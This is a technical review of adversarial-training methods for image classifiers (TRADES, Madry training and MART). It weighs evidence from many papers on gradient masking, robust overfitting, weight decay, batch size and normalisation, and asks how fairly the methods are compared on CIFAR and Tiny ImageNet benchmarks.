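Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust TRADES as a baseline for multi-class classification unless it includes their remedy. Their evidence supports this for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. The evidence is much weaker for CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 256, they found one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none in six at β = 3 or β = 6.

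Six stable runs cannot rule out an occasional failure. If a third of all runs were unstable, six in a row would still be stable about 9% of the time. The batch size of 256 may also have helped keep these runs stable, since smaller batches worsened the instability on CIFAR-100. Most CIFAR-10 comparisons use a batch size of 128.

Still, other evidence suggests that masking is uncommon on CIFAR-10 at the usual settings. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released, trained with β = 6, scored only 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Gowal and colleagues compared a 40-step PGD attack with a stronger set of attacks on networks trained with a batch size of 128. The stronger set lowered the TRADES score by 1.9 points and the Madry score by 3.1.

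The β = 1 result from the 2019 experiment is less secure. Its 49.14% comes from PGD-20, and the public list of stronger attacks covers only the β = 6 network. Both β and the batch size were in the range that caused trouble on CIFAR-100, although early stopping may have reduced the risk. Any instability would matter because the lead was only 2.1 points over the published Madry figure and 1.5 over the rerun.

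### Equal settings can favour one loss

Comparisons that give every method the same batch size and learning rate can mislead, as the counts of unstable runs show. Suppose a researcher compares TRADES at β = 3 with Madry training on CIFAR-100, using batches of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Judging by Li and colleagues' results, nearly every TRADES run would mask its gradients. PGD-10 would then overstate the robustness of TRADES, and TRADES would do badly under AutoAttack. With batches of 512, both effects would probably disappear.

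Both versions of the experiment would have matched settings, yet they could rank TRADES and Madry training differently. Li and colleagues' test with the label-based attack makes it likely that Madry training would be stable at all the same settings, but this is not certain because they counted unstable runs only for TRADES.

### Masking in MART

MART, the method that puts more weight on misclassified images, also has a divergence penalty, but its inner attack uses the true label. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* and checked for masking in three ways. PGD-20 caused more misclassifications than a single-step attack, white-box attacks caused more than transferred ones, and an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs did no better than PGD. They concluded that masking did not explain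 MART's gains.

Those checks did not rule out masking in other MART networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a much larger MART network, a WRN-70-16, with extra unlabelled images. Its accuracy fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks, which they describe as an extreme case of a moderate tendency.

The stronger attacks all used gradients. They included AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD and an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. This network's gradients were therefore still usable, but PGD-20 on the cross-entropy used them poorly. In Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES run, by contrast, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks had missed.

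One possible cause is the margin term in MART's loss, which penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. When Gowal and colleagues used a margin loss for the inner attack in Madry training, the gap between their weaker and stronger tests grew from 3.1 to 5.9 points. This is only indirect evidence, because MART uses its margin term to update the weights rather than to generate the attack.

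### Checks in newer work

Recent papers still report PGD-20 beside AutoAttack, but tuning a loss with PGD-20 can make the model less robust to AutoAttack. *ExGrad* (2026) proposes a training loss with an adjustable radius R. On CIFAR-10, raising R from 0.8 to 1.0 increased its PGD-20 lead over adversarial weight perturbation from 0.45 to 3.25 points but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy. At R = 1.2, PGD-20 accuracy reached 59.23%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell further.

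*MemLoss* (2025), which reuses attacked images from earlier in training, tested a TRADES-based CIFAR-10 network with more PGD steps and restarts. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the paper concludes that the network does not mask its gradients. The same test would have exposed the released logit-pairing model, which failed under a longer attack. It is less suited to detecting the failure that Li and colleagues found, where the most damaging attack used no gradients. *MemLoss* also reports AutoAttack results, which cover that case better.

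Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, includes the FOSC in an automated testing toolkit, as part of a quick screening before the compute-intensive attacks. He reports that the screening was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the screening misses, and those networks would end up with inflated scores.

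## Is it enough to match architecture, batch size and learning rate?

Matching architecture, batch size and learning rate is not enough. With all three fixed, changing weight decay alone can move the AutoAttack accuracy of Madry training by almost six points, and the choice of stopping point can matter about as much. Matched runs can also differ in how batch normalisation works during the attack and in how strong the inner attack is. Any of these choices can change natural or robust accuracy by more than the gap between two good losses.

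### Settings in published work

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues list the settings used by 21 adversarial-training methods on CIFAR-10, taken from the papers and their code. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 became common because Mądry's group had used it.

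Seven of the 21 methods used a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. A comparison between them could appear matched even though five used a weight decay of 0.0002, two used 0.0005, and training lengths ranged from 76 to 200 epochs.

Training recipes still differ between 2026 papers, even when they all use Madry training on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, use a weight decay of 0.0002 and batches of 128 for 200 epochs. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 256 for 110 epochs. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, use a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 for 100 epochs. They built their benchmark because such differences make it hard to tell a better algorithm from a more favourable set-up.

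### Madry training with one setting changed at a time

Pang and colleagues ran their own experiments from a single baseline recipe: batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 110 epochs, with the learning rate cut by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 105. They kept the checkpoint (the saved network) with the best PGD-10 accuracy. These are their results for Madry training on WRN-34-10:

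| Change to the baseline | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| Batch size 512 | 86.29% | 50.17% | not reported |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.47% | 55.49% | not reported |
| Running averages for normalisation during the attack | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |
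| Inner attack that stops early | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| Adam optimiser | 81.00% | 52.54% | 46.52% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09% | 57.31% | 53.00% |

The loss on attacked images is the same in every row except the last, where label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. AutoAttack accuracy still ranges from 46.43% to 53.00%. Random variation between runs is far too small to explain this range. When Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES network with five different seeds, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 0.10 points.

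Pang and colleagues report the result for Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at only one learning rate, 0.0001. Adam might do better with more careful tuning, so the result is less informative than it looks.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that more epochs of adversarial training make a network worse on new images, which rarely happens in ordinary training. They ran Madry training on a wide ResNet for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end.

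They call this robust overfitting. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on the training images kept improving and natural test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so someone watching only those two numbers would have seen no reason to stop training.

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Perturbation radius (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
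| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a released network, and its final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting under ℓ2 attacks, though on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy fell less, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from a sudden cut in the rate. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted. Common regularisation methods, such as masking out part of each image or blending pairs of images, did no better on their own than stopping early. The one clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3%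 to 59.8%.

Early stopping biases the result if researchers choose the checkpoint by its test accuracy, because the test images then help to select the network. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint. It scored 53.1% on the test images, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. So the bias was small, and a validation set removes it with almost no loss of accuracy.

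### Why the overfitting starts when the learning rate falls

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) varied when they cut the learning rate. Robust overfitting began soon after the cut, whenever they made it, and larger cuts made it worse. Without a cut, it did not appear by the end of training.

Their explanation is that smaller steps let the network fit fine details of individual attacked images. To test this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. After epoch 150, the network still classified fewer than a quarter of them correctly if the learning rate had not been cut. With a learning-rate cut, it got most of them right, but robust accuracy on test images fell. The network had apparently memorised details that did not help on new images.

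On SVHN, Rice and colleagues saw overfitting even before cutting the learning rate. They had started that run at 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, so the low rate itself, rather than a cut, may permit memorisation.

Lee and Chung trace the problem to particular images. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, ten seeds for each of six training methods, and tested each one at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. Lee and Chung argue that a network pushed to be confident about images it cannot learn robustly will memorise noise in them instead. They prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network that learns from another network's predictions.

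However, the number of such images does not predict how much a network overfits. The number falls to 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Yet Wang and colleagues found that Madry training on that network lost 6.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best and final checkpoints, compared with 5.2 on a ResNet-18.

Averaging the weights over recent updates can also reduce the damage. Pan and Yao keep a running average that covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. With architecture, batch size, learning rate and weight decay fixed, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Madry training from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered natural accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. It added only about a minute to a training time of nearly two hours. The benefit depends on the rest of the training setup, since Wang and colleagues gained only 2.4 points from weight averaging on a similar network with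 a different schedule.

### What weight decay does

Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10. Doubling the network's width while keeping the weight decay at 0.0002 added only 0.3 points. Weight decay barely affects natural accuracy, so a researcher who tuned it on natural images would have little reason to choose 0.0005.

Networks with less weight decay learn faster at first but begin to overfit sooner, which explains part of the effect. It cannot explain all of it, because the table already uses the best checkpoint from each run. Pang and colleagues also repeated the runs with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0002, moving the learning-rate cuts to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. These networks matched the baseline's natural accuracy but were still less robust. Plots of the decision boundary around test images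 showed wider margins at 0.0005, as expected of a more robust network, but they do not explain how weight decay widens the margins.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a network needs large weights to fit attacked training images, but that networks with large weights generalise poorly to new images. In its experiments, more weight decay shrank the weights and improved generalisation but made the training images harder to fit, and training failed completely at a weight decay of 0.01.

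Batch normalisation complicates this account. If a layer's output goes straight into batch normalisation, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change the result, because the normalisation divides the factor out. But it halves the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. Weight decay keeps the weights small and therefore raises the effective learning rate.

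*Weight Rescaling* (2021) describes this as the common explanation for why weight decay helps normalised networks. If low learning rates encourage memorisation, a higher effective rate could explain why more weight decay delays robust overfitting. This is only an inference from separate experiments, but it fits the timing Pang and colleagues observed.

There is no single best weight decay. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) searched a grid of values for Madry training on WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large ones kept the network from fitting the training images. The best value, 0.00089, gave 45.19% under AutoAttack, seven points below Pang and colleagues' baseline. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules and attack lengths, and Ghiasi and colleagues held back 10% of the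 training images. Their score rose to 50.03% when they instead adjusted the weight decay at every update to keep it in proportion to the loss gradient.

Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, and found that it added little to the benefit of early stopping. But the smallest value they tried was 0.0005, the largest of the three in common use, so their search did not cover the range in which published methods differed.

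### Batch size and learning rate as a pair

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 at a learning rate of 0.1 lowered Madry training's accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points. The larger batch reduces the number of updates in 110 epochs of CIFAR-10 from about 43,000 to about 10,800. The usual correction is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, so that one large-batch update moves the weights about as far as four small-batch updates. This recovered 5.3 of the 6.4 points.

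Too little training probably did not cause the original drop, since natural accuracy did not fall. A larger batch may make memorisation easier because it averages out more of the randomness in each update, much as a lower learning rate does. The correction is less reliable on ResNet-18, where it recovered most of the drop at a batch size of 512 but only 0.3 of 1.4 points at 256.

A comparison with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.1 for every method would seriously underrate Madry training, even though larger batches made TRADES more stable on CIFAR-100.

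### Batch normalisation during the attack

During the inner attack, Mądry's group and Rice et al. apply batch normalisation with the current batch's statistics ("train mode"), whereas the TRADES code uses the running averages ("eval mode").

Pang and colleagues compared the two modes for Madry training on six architectures. Eval mode raised natural accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. The gain in natural accuracy is larger than the 0.6-point gap between TRADES at β = 6 and Zhang and colleagues' own Madry run.

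They think train mode does harm because the network updates its running averages at every attack step. A ten-step attack adds ten batches of partly attacked images to those averages for each batch the network trains on, and the network then uses the averages at test time.

The choice of normalisation could matter more for losses that include natural images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed that natural and attacked images produce such different statistics that each kind needs its own normalisation layers. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) disputes this, finding that the statistics are similar when both kinds of image pass through layers with the same learned scales and shifts. Separating the statistics therefore seems to matter less than Xie and Yuille thought, and the best way to normalise mixed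 batches is still uncertain.

### The strength of the inner attack

Two runs of "Madry training" can use quite different attacks. In one variant, PGD stops soon after the network misclassifies the image instead of always taking all ten steps, so the training images stay closer to the originals. On WRN-34-10, this raised natural accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0. PGD-10 accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, so the exchange looks better under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack.

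Reducing the attack to a single FGSM step can remove almost all robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with single-step FGSM and saw its PGD-10 accuracy on validation images drop from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network remained robust to the single-step attack used in training, so the problem did not show up in the training loss.

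This collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, differs from robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting shows up even on the training images when the attack is stronger than the one used in training, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the training attack.

Pan saved the network every 100 batches to study the collapse more closely. Between two saved versions, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks were similar before the collapse and unrelated after it. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. About 70% of the robustness disappeared along the way, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so minimising it would do almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust average.

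Adversarial training with single-step attacks can work. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, several single-step methods with extra safeguards reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the best Madry result, in less than half the training time.

### Does early stopping bring Madry training level with TRADES?

Rice and colleagues tested their best Madry checkpoint with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. It kept 57.7% accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Under Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack, Madry training kept 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost every recent improvement on Madry training.

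TRADES had already benefited from the early stop built into its code. When Rice and colleagues reran it for the full 100 epochs, the best checkpoint was the one at which the code stops. The original Madry recipe continued for another 100 epochs after its first learning-rate cut. The published comparison was therefore between a TRADES network near its peak and a Madry network that had probably passed its own. In Rice and colleagues' run, Madry training fell 8.2 points from its peak, nearly as much as the nine-point lead reported for TRADES.

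This is strong evidence that the stopping point inflated the lead, but it does not show that the two losses are equally good. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for Madry training, whereas the TRADES code uses 0.0002. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, using the higher value raised Madry training's accuracy under PGD-10 by 4.5 points, about four times its 1.1-point advantage over TRADES. The architectures may also have differed. Rice and colleagues used WRN-28-10 and describe it as the TRADES network, but Zhang and colleagues used the deeper WRN-34-10.

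The ranking can even depend on which checkpoint a researcher reports. When Wang and colleagues trained both losses on WRN-34-10 for 200 epochs, TRADES led by 0.8 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoints and trailed by 0.3 at the final ones.

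## Does TRADES still beat Madry training when both are well tuned?

On CIFAR-10, when both losses use the same good training recipe, TRADES is usually about one point more accurate than Madry training under AutoAttack and about two points less accurate on natural images. Its lead under AutoAttack is far smaller than the nine-point lead of 2019, but it contradicts Rice and colleagues' conclusion that early stopping lets Madry training match TRADES. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which loss does better depends on the network and the type of attack.

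### One recipe for both losses

Pang and colleagues developed their training recipe on Madry training, then used it for TRADES. They trained and tested every network at a radius of 8/255. The table pairs networks with the same architecture, weight decay and batch-normalisation mode during the inner attack. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10. Each result gives natural accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

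| Network | Weight decay | Normalisation mode | Madry training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | train | 82.52% / 48.51% | 80.23% / 48.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | eval | 83.48% / 48.75% | 81.45% / 49.06% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | train | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | train | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | eval | 87.38% / 51.93% | 85.48% / 53.80% |
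| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | train | 86.73% / 49.03% | 84.50% / 51.18% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | train | 86.97% / 53.26% | 85.87% / 54.22% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | eval | 87.62% / 53.14% | 86.43% / 54.39% |

TRADES is more robust than Madry training but less accurate on natural images in all eight pairs. On the wide networks, it leads by 1.0 to 2.2 points under AutoAttack, many times the 0.10-point standard deviation that Pang and colleagues measured over five TRADES runs. Its leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points on ResNet-18 are small enough that another random seed might remove them.

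Pang and colleagues developed the recipe using Madry training, so any bias in it should favour that loss. This makes the TRADES lead more convincing.

The pairs also help explain why Rice and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave Madry training a higher weight decay than TRADES. The same mismatch on WRN-34-10 in train mode would put Madry training ahead, at 52.19% against 50.94%. When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 1.6 points at 0.0005 and by 2.2 points at 0.0002.

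Better tuning narrows the gap between TRADES and Madry training. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3.5 points to Madry training and 2.9 to TRADES on WRN-34-10, and 4.2 and 3.0 points respectively on WRN-34-20. A comparison at 0.0002 would therefore exaggerate the advantage of TRADES, even with matched settings.

### Each loss at its best setting

Equal settings need not be the best settings for both losses. On each wide network, Pang and colleagues tried nine combinations for Madry training, varying weight decay, normalisation mode, label smoothing and the activation function. They tried five for TRADES, none with label smoothing. These are the combinations with the highest AutoAttack accuracy:

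| Network | Best Madry training | Best TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 86.42% / 53.01% | 84.24% / 53.88% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.69% / 53.66% | 86.43% / 54.39% |

TRADES's lead in robust accuracy falls to 0.9 points on WRN-34-10 and 0.7 on WRN-34-20. On WRN-34-20, its natural accuracy is also 0.7 points higher. But another Madry-trained network of that size reached 87.86% natural accuracy and 53.23% under AutoAttack, so Madry training is still the better choice when natural accuracy matters more.

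Choosing the best of several test scores slightly inflates the results for both losses, probably more so for Madry training because it had more attempts. Label smoothing might also have helped TRADES. The remaining lead of 0.7 to 0.9 points may therefore be an underestimate, but these runs don't show by how much.

### A second laboratory, with and without extra data

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with Madry training, TRADES and MART, using a weight decay of 0.0005 and a ten-step inner attack. They chose each checkpoint on separate validation images and tested it with their strong set of gradient-based attacks. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection, labelled by a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

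| Loss | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Madry training | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% / 51.93% | 90.45% / 58.25% |

TRADES leads Madry training by 1.1 points without the extra images and by 1.0 with them. The images add about 7.5 points with either loss, so they matter far more than the choice of loss.

The Madry figures are averages over ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone. For TRADES and MART, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and reported the one with the better validation score, which slightly favours TRADES. If the spread is a standard deviation and TRADES varies as much as Madry training, picking the better of two runs adds about 0.13 points on average.

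It is less certain that TRADES lowers natural accuracy when no extra data is used. Its natural accuracy is 2.1 points below that of Madry training, but the Madry runs have a spread of 1.20 points. With extra data, the gap is 2.6 points and the spread falls to 0.25, so the drop is almost certainly real.

When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, MART is as robust as TRADES, but its natural accuracy is 2.2 points lower. With the extra images, MART is no more robust than Madry training, whereas TRADES keeps nearly the same lead over Madry training as it has without them.

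### Is it the attack or the loss?

Gowal and colleagues combined each training loss with three inner attacks to separate the effect of the TRADES attack from that of its loss. One attack raises the cross-entropy on the true label, another raises the KL divergence from the natural prediction, and the third raises a margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the logit of the true class.

They tested every network with a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss and with the stronger set of attacks. The first three columns of results are for CIFAR-10 only.

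| Training loss | Inner attack | Natural accuracy | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks | Stronger attacks, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Madry | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Madry | margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
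| TRADES | margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

For any given inner attack, the TRADES loss gives a more robust network than the Madry loss. Without extra images, the difference is 2.0 points with the cross-entropy attack, 2.5 with the margin attack and 3.4 with the KL attack. With extra images, it ranges from 0.6 to 2.6 points. So the advantage of TRADES comes from the loss it uses to update the weights.

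When TRADES was trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images, replacing its label-free KL attack with the label-based cross-entropy attack raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points and natural accuracy by 0.3. With extra images, the KL attack was better by 0.5 points, but a difference that small could come from the choice of runs. Li and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy attack kept TRADES from masking its gradients on CIFAR-100.

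The KL attack has a larger effect on the Madry loss, raising natural accuracy by 3.4 points and lowering robust accuracy by 2.3. A likely reason is that the attack may push the prediction for a misclassified natural image towards the true class, giving the Madry loss an easier image to learn from.

The margin attack produced the clearest sign of gradient masking. Madry training with the margin attack is the most robust of the six combinations under PGD-40, but its robust accuracy falls by 5.9 points under the stronger attacks, leaving it second from last. With extra images, the drop is 6.4 points. The TRADES loss roughly halves this drop. An experimenter who used only PGD-40 would have chosen the wrong inner attack and ranked Madry training above TRADES.

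### Training Madry networks at a larger radius

TRADES might do better than Madry training because it balances natural and robust accuracy differently. If so, pushing Madry training towards robustness should produce similar results. Gowal and colleagues did this by increasing the radius of the inner attack by 10% and 20%, while still testing at 8/255.

| Training radius | Madry | TRADES | Madry, extra images | TRADES, extra images |
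|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% / 50.80% | 82.74% / 51.91% | 90.93% / 58.41% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% / 51.65% | 82.93% / 52.80% | 90.16% / 58.72% | 86.86% / 59.21% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% / 51.81% | 81.85% / 52.50% | 89.39% / 58.77% | 85.79% / 58.64% |

At 9.6/255, Madry training comes within 0.1 points of ordinary TRADES in robust accuracy and has 0.9 points more natural accuracy. On its own, this would suggest that TRADES has no advantage beyond how it balances natural and robust accuracy.

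But TRADES can also benefit from a larger radius. In Gowal and colleagues' detailed results without extra images, it gains 0.9 points at 8.8/255, although they say in their main text that it does not gain in the same way. With the best radius for each loss, TRADES leads by 1.0 points in robust accuracy and has 0.7 points less natural accuracy. The larger radius removes only about a tenth of the original lead in robust accuracy.

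Tuning the radius reduces TRADES's lead more with extra images. Madry training gains 0.4 points from a larger radius and TRADES gains nothing, so the lead at the best radii shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7 points. These results support a modest advantage for TRADES after allowing for the balance between clean and robust accuracy. They don't show the whole trade-off for either loss, which would take several values of β as well as several radii.

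### Weight averaging and other ways to smooth training

Weight averaging, which leaves the loss unchanged, can improve Madry training more than switching to TRADES does. Gowal and colleagues report gains of 1.41 points from weight averaging and 1.11 from TRADES. In their detailed results, a slightly better averaging rate gave 84.91% natural accuracy and 52.31% robust accuracy, both higher than ordinary TRADES.

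The gain depended on the averaging rate. At the fastest of the nine rates tested, where the average covers only the most recent updates, averaging lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points. With the slower rates, the averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so checkpoint choice mattered less.

Neither network in the paired runs used averaging, so averaging cannot explain why TRADES did better. It could still make TRADES unnecessary if averaging and TRADES help in the same way, for example by smoothing the loss surface. A direct test would train networks with each loss, with and without averaging. Gowal and colleagues instead combined TRADES, averaging, a smooth activation function and a larger network in their final models.

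*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) provides a related test with adversarial weight perturbation, another smoothing technique. Gowal and colleagues suspect that weight averaging already has a similar effect. On a WRN-34-10, weight perturbation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.63% to 53.57% for Madry training and from 52.92% to 55.85% for TRADES, so TRADES's lead grew from 1.3 to 2.3 points. Tuning may explain part of that growth, since Sournac and colleagues used a different perturbation strength for each loss and gave only TRADES a ten-epoch warm-up.

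Another smoothing method had the opposite result. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, add a penalty that encourages the logits to change at a steady rate along the line from an image to its attacked copy. They added it to both losses on a ResNet-18:

| Loss | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Madry training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.20% / 48.00% |
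| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 80.02% / 47.47% |

The penalty improved Madry training by 1.3 points under AutoAttack but did not help TRADES, so Madry training ended up ahead on both measures. An addition to the recipe can therefore reverse a one-point lead. TRADES may not have benefited because it already limits how far the predictions change between the two images, so the new penalty adds less.

### Newer comparisons on CIFAR-10

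Sournac and colleagues trained networks with each loss, using three random seeds and several kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the network depends less on particular details. They used the same batch size, learning rate, weight decay and length of training for Madry training and TRADES, and set β in TRADES to 6. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also retrained networks three times with each of these two losses, using a smaller and a larger network.

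| Source | Network and augmentation | Madry training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sournac and colleagues | WRN-34-10, basic | 85.11% / 51.63% | 84.53% / 52.92% |
| Sournac and colleagues | WRN-34-10, Cutout | 84.42% / 52.07% | 85.63% / 53.28% |
| Sournac and colleagues | WRN-34-10, AugMix | 83.38% / 52.17% | 84.06% / 47.71% |
| *Robust Alignment* | ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% |
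| *Robust Alignment* | WRN-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% |

Apart from the AugMix runs, TRADES beats Madry training by 0.9 to 1.3 points under AutoAttack, in line with the results from 2020. Its natural accuracy is lower in three of these four pairs. With Cutout, which hides part of each training image, TRADES is 1.2 points better on both natural and AutoAttack accuracy.

TRADES was unreliable when trained with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image. Its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.76 points over three seeds, against 0.18 for Madry training. The average of 47.71% and that deviation would fit two normal runs at about 52% and one failed run below 40%. Such a failure would resemble the unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100, but establishing gradient masking would require comparing PGD and Square Attack on that network. Whether or not masking occurred,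 β = 6 and a batch size of 128 did not guarantee a stable result on CIFAR-10.

Sournac and colleagues also measured whether the networks were less certain when they were wrong, which matters if a system can decline to answer. Their main score is the share of all images that the network answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off for declining uncertain answers, so lower is better. Under AutoAttack, Madry training scored 12.32 and TRADES 12.82 with basic augmentation, and 12.20 and 12.46 with Cutout. TRADES made fewer mistakes in these tests, but its uncertainty was a poorer guide to which answers were mistakes.

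### Tables that do not test the loss

Recent papers contain many more CIFAR-10 scores, but not all come from new, matched runs. Wang and Liu's paper and *Robust Alignment* report identical natural and AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 under both Madry training and TRADES, so these two sets of scores count as one experiment.

Both papers also compare their own methods with about a dozen others, mostly using scores copied from earlier publications. Such comparisons can be unreliable, as two CIFAR-100 tables in *Robust Alignment* show. For MAIL, a method that gives images near the decision boundary a different weight, one table lists 60.74% natural accuracy and 22.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the next lists 46.50% and 16.70%. The networks are ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, which have similar designs and the same depth, so the gap probably has more to do with the training runs than with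 the architecture.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) retrained their baselines in *Generalist++*, using each method's own public code and setting β = 1 for TRADES. On ResNet-18, TRADES was 4.1 points below Madry training in AutoAttack accuracy and 3.6 points above it in natural accuracy. On WRN-32-10, TRADES was 3.7 points more robust, with almost the same natural accuracy. The low β explains why TRADES might favour natural accuracy, but not why the robustness ranking changed between networks. Since the training code also differed, these results are weak evidence of how the losses compare when well tuned.

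### Other datasets and ℓ2 attacks

TRADES' lead over Madry training is less consistent outside CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks. The table combines ℓ∞ results from *Robust Alignment* with ℓ2 results from Wang and Liu, all averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Network | Madry training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.51% / 27.71% |
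| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.75% / 16.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 51.14% / 20.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | 87.76% / 66.36% | 83.99% / 65.93% |
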